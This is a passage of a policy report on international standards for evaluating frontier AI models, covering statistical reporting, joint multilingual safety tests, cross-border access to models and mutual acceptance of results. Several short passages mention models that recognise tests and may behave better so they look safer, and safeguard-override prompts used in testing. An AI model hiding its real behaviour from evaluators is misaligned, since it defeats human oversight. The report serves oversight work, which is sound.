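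A standard also has to specify which questions a reported percentage covers. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on statistical methods, distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider population are larger because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. An evaluator can therefore find a clear difference between two models on a benchmark but be unable to show that they differ on the wider population. A government buying a product or assessing a danger nearly always needs to know about accuracy on the wider population.

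*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because two can overlap even when the interval for the difference between the models' scores excludes zero. Evaluators should calculate that interval directly.

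### What goes in the report

The Network's guidance has only one bullet point on statistical uncertainty and no section on reporting, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. The American draft differs most in this area, with a third of its structure devoted to analysing and reporting results. It covers statistical analysis, sharing data for individual questions, and qualifying evaluators' claims, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Governments that want comparable results should probably start from the American draft for this part of the method.

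The San Diego points outline how to report evaluations. Evaluators should describe each one separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. Members did not settle how much to disclose or how flexible a report template should be.

In Canada's post on disclosure, ISED proposes that evaluators always report the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also proposes that they withhold weapons-related questions, working methods for getting around safeguards, and part of the test set. A developer might receive the full details of a weakness, a trusted government agency somewhat less, and the public a general description. The invented report below would satisfy most of these requirements.

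| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Finds a planted security flaw in a program of up to 1,000 lines, without human help |
| Tasks | Version 2.1 of the test; 1,000 tasks, 300 of them kept for the final score |
| Model | Exact version, server provider and dates; safeguards off |
| Elicitation | 40 prompts tried on the tuning set; highest reasoning setting |
| Attempts | Five per task: 20% solved on one attempt, 48% at least once in five |
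| Scoring | By program; a person checked 50 transcripts and found no cheating |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the single-attempt score: 16% to 24%, for similar tasks |
| Interests | The developer gave free access to the model and paid nothing |

The 48% falls between the 20% and 67% in the earlier example, so the model is fairly consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. A minister needs only the claim and the scores, but another laboratory would need the rest to repeat the test.

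Reports on whole AI systems are harder to compare. A customer-service chatbot combines a model with company documents, filters and sometimes tools, so a test that suits one chatbot may not suit another. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing a system in conditions close to its real use, and lists how to compare such tests as an unsolved problem.

### Why a fixed test goes out of date

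Even a careful method can produce results that predict little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Several faults contribute to this gap.

Published questions end up in training data, so a later model may have been trained on the answers. Authors sometimes add a unique string of text to a test so that developers can filter the test out, but ISED considers it generally difficult to keep public material out of training sets. Tests also become saturated. When every leading model scores 97% or 98%, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

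Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Some mention the test in their written reasoning, and the Network wants evaluators to report when this happens. A model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed, and researchers have no settled way of measuring how often that happens. Such awareness is perhaps the most worrying problem for tests of dangerous behaviour, because it could make a model look safer than it is.

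*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers. Much of that range exceeds the 6-point gap between the two laboratories above. An institute could follow a standard perfectly, publish a narrow confidence interval, and still be wrong by far more than the interval allows, because the interval accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen format. Running the same test in two formats would at least reveal the problem.

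Versioning and private test sets can repair some of these faults:

| Fault | Versioning | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Replaces them after the leak | Largely prevents the leak |
| Saturation | Brings in harder tasks | No help |
| Models that recognise tests | Little help | Little help |
| Poor prediction of real use | Helps if new versions draw on evidence from real use | No help |

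Versioning means numbering each edition of a test, so that everyone knows which edition produced a score. The Network suggests a three-part number in which the first part changes only when the design changes significantly. Scores from different editions are not directly comparable. If one model scores 90% on version 1 and its successor scores 70% on version 2, the successor may well be better. Evaluators can check by running several older models on both versions to see how much harder version 2 is.

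An independent body keeps a private test set and runs it for everyone. NIST started such a programme in July 2026, initially for models that interpret images and video, with data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The secrecy is also imperfect, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's own servers has to send it the questions and depend on the developer not to keep them.

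### Routes to a formal standard

Guidance from the Network has no legal force. Governments that want a method to have more authority can take it to a formal standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and ETSI began as Europe's telecommunications standards institute.

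| Route | Who takes part | Usual speed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members | Seven months from San Diego to the first guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC | One national body per country, including China's | Often about three years | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies from European countries | Often about three years, with delays on AI | Following a standard that the EU has officially cited creates a presumption of compliance with the law |
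| ETSI | Companies, agencies and research bodies, which join directly | Often quicker for technical specifications | Mostly voluntary, though some of its standards support EU law |

Most formal AI standards so far cover how organisations manage or secure AI, more than how to measure a frontier model. ISO and IEC published a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and a technical specification on testing AI systems in 2025. CEN and CENELEC released a draft on quality management under the AI Act for public comment in October 2025. ETSI has issued a European standard on basic cybersecurity for AI. None of these explains how to elicit and score a frontier model's abilities, which is the Network's job.

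The United States has tried to speed up the formal route by writing "zero drafts" for the standards bodies to work from. In 2025 NIST published an outline for one of them, a general framework for testing AI that it intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a separate draft, NIST AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations and was open for comment until 6 October 2026. Both drafts describe the testing process and leave the choice of tasks to the user.

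The same division seems right for an international standard. Three years is too long to wait for a set of questions that may leak or become too easy within months. The rules on separating tuning data from final data, counting attempts, stating uncertainty and numbering versions change much more slowly. Governments could send those rules to ISO and IEC and let the Network maintain the tests.

The Network's guidance could gain some legal effect more quickly through European law. As the Network notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it does not prescribe one method. A company could use the guidance today to help meet that requirement, although following it does not prove compliance.

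### What the OECD can add

The OECD is better placed to help people find and understand tests than to write them. Its observatory already includes a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, but a listing there does not guarantee that a test works. The catalogue would be more useful to evaluators if each entry gave the test's current version, the languages it covers, who holds any private questions, and whether it has leaked or become saturated. Adding these details would be cheap, and the Secretariat could keep them up to date.

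The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, have a different purpose. They rate AI in nine areas, such as language, problem-solving and physical manipulation, on five-level scales whose top level corresponds to human ability. A minister can understand such a scale more easily than a pass@5 score. But the levels are broad, so a model could become considerably better at finding security flaws without moving up a level. The indicators also describe general ability and don't measure danger separately. They depend on the quality of the tests behind them, and an inflated benchmark score could mislead the experts who assign the levels.

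The OECD's wider membership could help most with testing models in different languages, where the Network's guidance is least detailed. India and Brazil belong to GPAI but not to the Network. Their experts could write tasks in local languages, which would be better than translating American ones. The Network could then check that the tasks are equally difficult in each language before anyone compares the scores.

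## Running joint tests and getting access to models across borders

Governments can find out whether a common method works by having several institutes apply it to the same model. In a joint test, the institutes agree on a model, a few risks and a set of tasks. Native speakers translate the tasks, and one or more institutes run the model on them. Another language model grades the answers, and then people who know each language grade them again. The institutes try to explain the differences.

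The Network has published three such exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the methodological problems would arise with any model.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot that included results in Swahili and Yoruba. All three exercises were meant to improve testing more than to rank models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the early ones showed that small changes in method can greatly alter results. Participants looked for the causes in the later exercises.

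| | Languages (February 2025) | Agents: leaks and fraud (July 2025) | Agents: cybersecurity (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One open-weight, one closed, both unnamed | Two open-source, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Tasks | Over 6,000 translated prompts | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools | Two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
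| Scoring | One judge model, plus people | Two judge models, plus people | Task completed or not, ten attempts each |
| Main result | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | Pass rates of 57% and 35% in each model's best language | Faults in the test environment on 13–40% of failed tasks |

### Safety across languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that hold in English also hold in other languages, and whether a language model can reliably grade answers in those languages. Institutes from eight countries and the EU took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which started from 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Some prompts were harmless. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and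 did not help anyone do the harm in question. Where the model grading the answers and a person disagreed, the person's grade counted.

Answers in other languages were usually less safe than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The models had the most difficulty with attempts to override their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

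The judge model disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. An error of that size is larger than the gap the exercise was meant to measure. If human graders scored a model at 70% in Japanese and all the judge's errors were too lenient, the judge would report 89%, which could make Japanese look safer than English.

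Translation caused other problems. Some prompts kept English names in the middle of a sentence in another language, and some referred to Japanese media figures. In Canada's work on Cantonese, translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin. The Canadian team wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. A request that is criminal in one country may be lawful in another, where a helpful answer should not count as a failure. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, which makes the test fairer but the versions less alike.

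Human grades were also imperfect. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few annotators to check one another's grades. The published results come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent.

### AI agents

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents instead of chatbots and changed their method. They used two judge models instead of one. Annotators recorded whether an agent's output was comprehensible, in the right language, logically consistent and free of invented content, which helps distinguish a dangerous agent from an incapable one. The institutes also translated the instructions to the agents and judges to see what difference that made.

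The part on leaks and fraud, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used 158 distinct tasks, so the figure of about 1,500 seems to count each translation separately. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hostile instruction along the way, or were vague enough to go wrong by accident. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone. Graders read everything the agent did, including its reasoning and tool use, because an agent can behave unsafely on the way to a harmless result.

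The pass rate in English was about 40%. The best result for a single model on a single type of risk was about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. UK AISI treats this as a hint that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but notes that the models and topics differed. A low score also does not necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous, because agents failed if they refused a harmless task and, in some tasks, if they could not use their tools.

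The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but the difference may be due to chance. A 40% pass rate on 158 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 48%. Comparing the languages task by task might reduce this uncertainty, provided the translations are equally difficult.

The judge models did worse than in February, with grades that differed from those of human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks. The real disagreement may be higher, because annotators could see the judges' grades while they worked. After the second exercise, Vij and colleagues had recommended blind grading, which would be easy to introduce in the next exercise.

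In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes started from identical settings and then each varied something. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness setting made one model perform worse and barely affected the other.

The faults in the test environment were more serious. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and runs into such faults on 40% of the failures. That puts 24 failures in doubt, so the agent's true score could be anywhere from 40% to 64%. Agents could still solve the tasks by other means, so a better agent might have worked around the faults, but an evaluator who looked only at the score would not know about them. UK AISI recommends testing settings on a few tasks first, reading the transcripts, and considering whether to exclude tasks with repeated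 faults.

### Who runs the model

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no case in the published records of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya's role grew from grading and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to also writing ten new fraud tasks and their tools in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. A lack of money can't fully explain these limited roles, since Canada is a rich country, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger one.

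In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and this division of labour gave the people best able to notice the errors the least control over the grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring.

There is still a reasonable case for having one institute run all the tests, as happens now, because a uniform set-up makes differences between languages easier to interpret. If nine institutes each used their own platform, the variation flagged as a problem in the first exercise would return. In February 2025, Japan and Australia each reran the tests in one language in a slightly different computing environment. If every participant did this, the lead institute could keep a uniform set-up for the main results, while the others checked its work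 and learned to run a test themselves.

### What a joint test needs

An institute needs little more than an ordinary research budget to join a test of a downloadable model, but much more to join a test of one that is unreleased or available only to selected customers.

| Need | Downloadable model | Unreleased or restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can obtain the model | The developer has to agree, and its government may have to as well |
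| Computing | Rented servers | A sealed facility, or the developer's own servers |
| Staff | Evaluators and native speakers | The same, with security clearance if tasks or results are secret |
| Legal cover | The model's licence | Agreements on trade secrets, export controls and passing on results |
| Budget | Translation, grading and computing | The same, plus secure facilities and lawyers |
| Publication | Agree whether to name the models | Agree beforehand who sees what, and what the developer may remove |

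Grading can use up much of the budget. With 699 prompts in ten languages and two models, the second exercise could have produced nearly 14,000 answers, although some languages had only part of the prompt set. If each answer took two minutes to grade, one person would need about 470 hours, and having a second person grade every answer would double the total.

A government that lacks the staff for joint tests can hire them. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and a university institute, according to its Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Getting access to models is harder, because spending money does not entitle a government to test a foreign company's unreleased model. The access must also be sufficient. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that Adan and colleagues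 use, requires at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions, adequate computing power and time, and control over the analysis.

Access to models before release has so far come mostly from voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two. An institute can therefore learn from an ally's test without repeating it, if the two have agreed on terms in advance.

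### The order to Anthropic and the "trusted partners" idea

A developer's consent may not be enough for access to models across borders. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a limited group for defensive cybersecurity.

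The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

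The order's wording would also have covered staff at an allied safety institute, so an evaluator there could have lost access to the model overnight, halfway through a test. American evaluators would have faced the same problem during the general shutdown.

G7 leaders met at Évian three days later. On the sidelines, delegates and US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The EU was already seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. No European bank had access, although experts feared that attackers could use the model against banks. President Macron told reporters that he expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be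 shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

The US government eased the order before any such scheme appeared. It first let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the company also offered the US government more early access to models that could affect national security, and said it hoped to extend Mythos 5 to more users, including some abroad. The US government thus came out of the dispute with better access than before, while other governments had only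 Anthropic's stated hope of extending access abroad.

It is unclear whether governments took the trusted-partners idea any further. Lifting the order removed the immediate need for it, but another order could recreate the problem within a day. The idea was also broader than evaluators need, since it was meant to let partners use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Evaluators need access only for a few named people, for a limited time and on secure computers. A standing exemption for such testing would be a smaller request to Washington, and the G7 could make it before the next dispute.

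### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have since offered somewhat more access, though mainly to private organisations. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

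Anthropic's access arrangement with METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, is the most detailed so far. Six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They will not see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its analysis. Anthropic can't block publication but can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. A joint government test could use the same publication rule.

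Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already have a joint business, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant dealings with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. It had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports.

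Some security specialists doubt how much a small team can check. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Others in the industry welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both reactions are fair, since six insiders will learn things no outsider could but will also miss a good deal.

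Foreign institutes benefit only indirectly. The evaluators Anthropic has named include METR, Accenture, SecureBio and Hugging Face, and none is a government institute. Other governments can read what METR publishes, but they can't choose what it examines and may not see the parts it removes. A private evaluator's report may also contain little about Kiswahili or Italian law. Governments could ask developers to let embedded evaluators brief the institutes in the Network and add a few of the institutes' questions to the evaluators' list. This would be a small burden on developers, though they are under no obligation to agree.

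### Sharing results about dangerous abilities

The argument for sharing such results is strongest when the danger crosses borders quickly. If one institute finds that a model can break into banking software, banks everywhere need to prepare, including those in countries that have never had access to the model. Sharing also helps institutes find faults in one another's methods.

Security agencies have good reasons to object to sharing detailed results. These can show an attacker what to try and, like the test questions, are more likely to leak as more people hold them.

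Developers also have commercial objections. An unreleased model's abilities are a trade secret, and European governments openly want to depend less on American technology, so an American company may suspect that its results will help a competitor. The June order may also lead developers to prefer evaluators who report to as few governments as possible. It cut off customers worldwide from two Anthropic models after Amazon and other companies had warned the US government about weaknesses in them.

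Institutes can avoid much of the conflict by sharing the warning without the method. To protect its banks, a government needs to know which model is involved, what it can do, how reliably, when it will be released and what defenders should fix. It seldom needs the prompts or the transcripts. Because everyone has more reason to stall after a frightening result, the institutes should settle before the test who will receive the warning and how soon, what the developer may remove, and whether any partner's freedom-of-information law could force disclosure.

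Results are harder to compare this way, because a bare warning can't be checked. One alternative is to send the test to the model. In NIST's programme of private tests, organisations can submit their own data and tasks, and NIST reports how leading models perform on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme covers subjects such as genomics and public safety, so it is not a test of dangerous abilities. But an institute with access to a restricted model could offer its allies the same service, running their tasks and returning only the scores. The allies wouldn't handle the model, but they would have to trust the host to run the tasks properly, much as Kenya had to trust Singapore.

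## Accepting test results from another country

Trusting a partner to run a test properly matters more when the result helps to decide whether a company has obeyed the law. A researcher who doubts a foreign result can set it aside, but a regulator that relies on one may have to defend its decision in court. Before it does so, several things should be true:

- The test measured a risk that the regulator's own law covers.
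- The model tested is the one the company is selling.
- The evaluators followed a method the regulator knows and considers good enough.
- Somebody has checked that the evaluators are competent and independent of the developer.
- The regulator can see the records if it has doubts.
- The law allows the regulator to use the result.

Governments have largely managed this for chemicals, through an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

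### How the chemicals system works

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries has to give each one evidence about the pesticide's safety. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, it usually has to run each test only once. The system covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*.

The OECD publishes guidelines for carrying out each kind of test and revises them as the science improves. It has separate principles of *good laboratory practice* for how a laboratory plans, records and archives its studies, because a laboratory can choose the right method and still mislabel its samples or alter its data. The principles are based on rules the US Food and Drug Administration published in 1976. According to the OECD's introduction to the principles, an American-led group of experts from 17 countries and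 several international bodies developed them.

In 1981 the OECD Council adopted a binding Decision that requires members to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. The same act only recommends that countries use those guidelines and principles in their own testing. The duty covers only the data, so each government still decides whether a pesticide is safe enough to sell.

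A government also needs to know whether a foreign laboratory followed the rules. According to the Government of Canada, in 1989 the Council required members to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and limited the duty to accept data to countries that have an authority to do this. A later act lets non-members join by adhering to the 1981 and 1989 acts. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had done so by 2019.

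### What the system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, puts the net saving from its chemical safety programme, most of it due to MAD, at about EUR 309 million a year. Nearly two-thirds of the gross saving comes from new pesticides. The OECD estimated that companies launch 11 a year, that testing each one costs EUR 21.5 million, and that companies sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. They have to test in one region anyway, which leaves 2.5 regions where regulators might demand repeats. From surveys of industry, the OECD estimated that without MAD these regulators would refuse 35% of the data. The saving is therefore

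11 × 21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ EUR 207 million.

Similar calculations for industrial chemicals and for biocides, such as disinfectants, bring the total to about EUR 318 million, including small savings from common paperwork. The OECD then subtracted EUR 8.4 million for its Secretariat and for delegates' time and travel.

The 35% is the least certain figure, because nobody can observe what regulators would do without MAD. The OECD considers it conservative. At 10%, the saving on pesticides would be only EUR 59 million. The costs also leave out the national inspectors on whom the system depends. Even so, the savings at 10% would be several times the costs the OECD counted.

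Accepting another country's test results is most valuable when a few products need expensive tests and sell in many markets. Frontier models fit that description, but a company saves money only if the second country would otherwise have made it repeat the test. Few governments require particular tests of AI models yet, so there is less duplication to eliminate than there was for pesticides.

### Which parts exist for AI

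| Part of the chemicals system | Closest counterpart for AI | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test guidelines | The Network's guidance of July 2026 | Partial: covers how to run automated tests, not which ones to run |
| Good laboratory practice | The Network's advice on recording settings and separating tasks | Partial: voluntary, and nobody inspects for it |
| National inspection | California's schemes for approving and registering auditors | Mostly missing: due in 2028 and 2029 |
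| Binding Decision to accept data | None, since the OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation | Missing |
| Entry for non-members | GPAI's open membership | Partial: the forum exists, but there is no acceptance system to join |

Inspection is probably the most urgent gap, because regulators can't judge a foreign report without knowing whether the evaluators were competent. Governments could fill it by accrediting evaluators, which means a recognised body checks their competence and can withdraw its approval. The standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for testing laboratories but does not specify what a competent test of a frontier model involves.

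California has passed two laws on AI auditing, both signed in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also plan for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or neglect cybersecurity. The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must follow independence rules, but registration seems to require less proof of expertise than approval under SB 813.

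BSA, a software industry group, called it premature for a state to create its own framework for verifiers. If every government created its own, an evaluator would need separate approval in each place. SB 813 partly reduces this problem by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and let organisations reuse reports prepared for similar requirements. The provision does not limit this to American reports, so an evaluator approved abroad might be able to reuse some of its paperwork.

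The think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office oversee an accreditation scheme. Outside assessment would be the default, and developers would be exempt only if they searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

An accreditation body would have to decide how far an evaluator may depend on the company it tests. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. For the investigation, METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A rule against all such help would exclude most small evaluators, but a regulator abroad would at least want to know about any such help.

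### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

Developers revise an AI model, its instructions and its safeguards after release, whereas a chemical stays the same after a laboratory has tested it. A regulator can deal with this by accepting a result only for an exact version with stated settings, but somebody then has to decide which changes require a new test. In Illinois, developers largely decide this themselves, but they must publish how they determine when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Regulators would need a common rule to accept results from other countries.

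Models, unlike chemicals, can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Good laboratory practice protects regulators against careless or dishonest laboratories, but if a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, an inspector checking the evaluators' records might find nothing wrong.

Regulators can accept a study from another country because they trust how the laboratory did it, and then decide for themselves what it means. AI evaluations often fail to predict what happens in real use, which is a serious objection to accepting them this way but doesn't rule it out. Chemical test methods had matured before governments agreed to accept one another's data, yet animal tests still don't predict harm to people perfectly. AI evaluators may learn to produce repeatable results well before they can predict real harm, and a repeatable but uninformative test could then satisfy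 every regulator at once.

Toxicologists sometimes predict a chemical's effects from tests on a similar one, a technique called read-across. Before the OECD published guidance on such methods, regulators generally used the results only in the country that had produced them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows a similar inference between AI models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Until governments agree on how to judge similarity, other regulators have little reason to accept an exemption that a developer has claimed in Europe.

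### What current laws require

| Place | What developers must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess systemic risks; those that sign the code send the AI Office a report before a model goes on the market | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exemptions |
| California | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of risk assessments | None required |
| New York, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California | None required |
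| Illinois, with the framework from January 2028 | Almost the same as California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| US federal government, UK, Japan | Nothing specific to testing before release | Whatever the company agrees to |

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the report to the AI Office on how the developer identified, analysed and reduced those risks.

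American states have made their AI laws compatible mainly by copying each other. New York took its framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk from California, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Illinois then followed closely, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. The states needed no treaty or joint body to do this, and governments abroad could copy laws in the same way.

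All three states apply their heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so it covers some models that the state laws do not.

New York's legislators considered outside audits but dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires them. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

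The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework but doesn't have to test the model, whereas the EU's external evaluators do. A company therefore can't substitute an Illinois audit for an EU evaluation, even if it hires the same firm for both.

Illinois can designate a federal standard that developers may meet to comply with the state law. The standard must be at least equivalent to the state law on incident reporting and audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a similar way. California and New York have similar provisions. These provisions cover only federal standards, so a developer can't use them to rely on the EU's code.

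More audit laws may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Governments that want compatible audits would benefit from comparing drafts before then, because copying provisions from another country's draft is easier than amending a law after it passes.

### One report under two laws

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU code plans to release a model in Europe and Illinois in 2028. It hires an independent evaluator, whose report covers cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the manipulation of people.

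| Part of the report | Use in the EU | Use in Illinois | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and method | Supports the report to the AI Office | Supports the developer's risk assessment | Yes, until the model changes |
| Cyberattack results | Relevant | Relevant if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Partly |
| Chemical weapons results | Relevant | Relevant if the help is expert-level and not already public | Yes, if the evaluator compared it with public sources |
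| Manipulation results | Relevant | No direct counterpart in the definition of catastrophic risk | Little |
| Evaluator's independence | Required, unless exempt | Developer must summarise how far outsiders were involved | Yes |
| Judgement that the risk is acceptable | Made under the code | Made under the developer's published framework | No |

Most of the test data are useful in both places, but the judgements are not. MAD makes much the same distinction between data and judgements. The evaluator could make more of the report reusable with little extra work by recording which attacks had human help and checking what an ordinary web search reveals about the weapons questions. It would have to know about both laws before starting the tests.

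The annual audit in Illinois would still be a separate job. The auditor could use the evaluator's report as evidence that the developer had carried out its risk assessment, but would also have to examine internal controls and how the developer responds to incidents.

Access to the records is another obstacle. For security reasons, an Illinois developer can stop the auditor from copying or removing documents, and can redact the report even for state officials. A regulator in Brussels or Tokyo that doubted the findings would probably depend on the developer's goodwill to see the records. Chemical regulators can rely on the inspectorate in the laboratory's own country to audit a study, and AI regulators would need a similar arrangement.

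### Mapping, a shared template or legal acceptance

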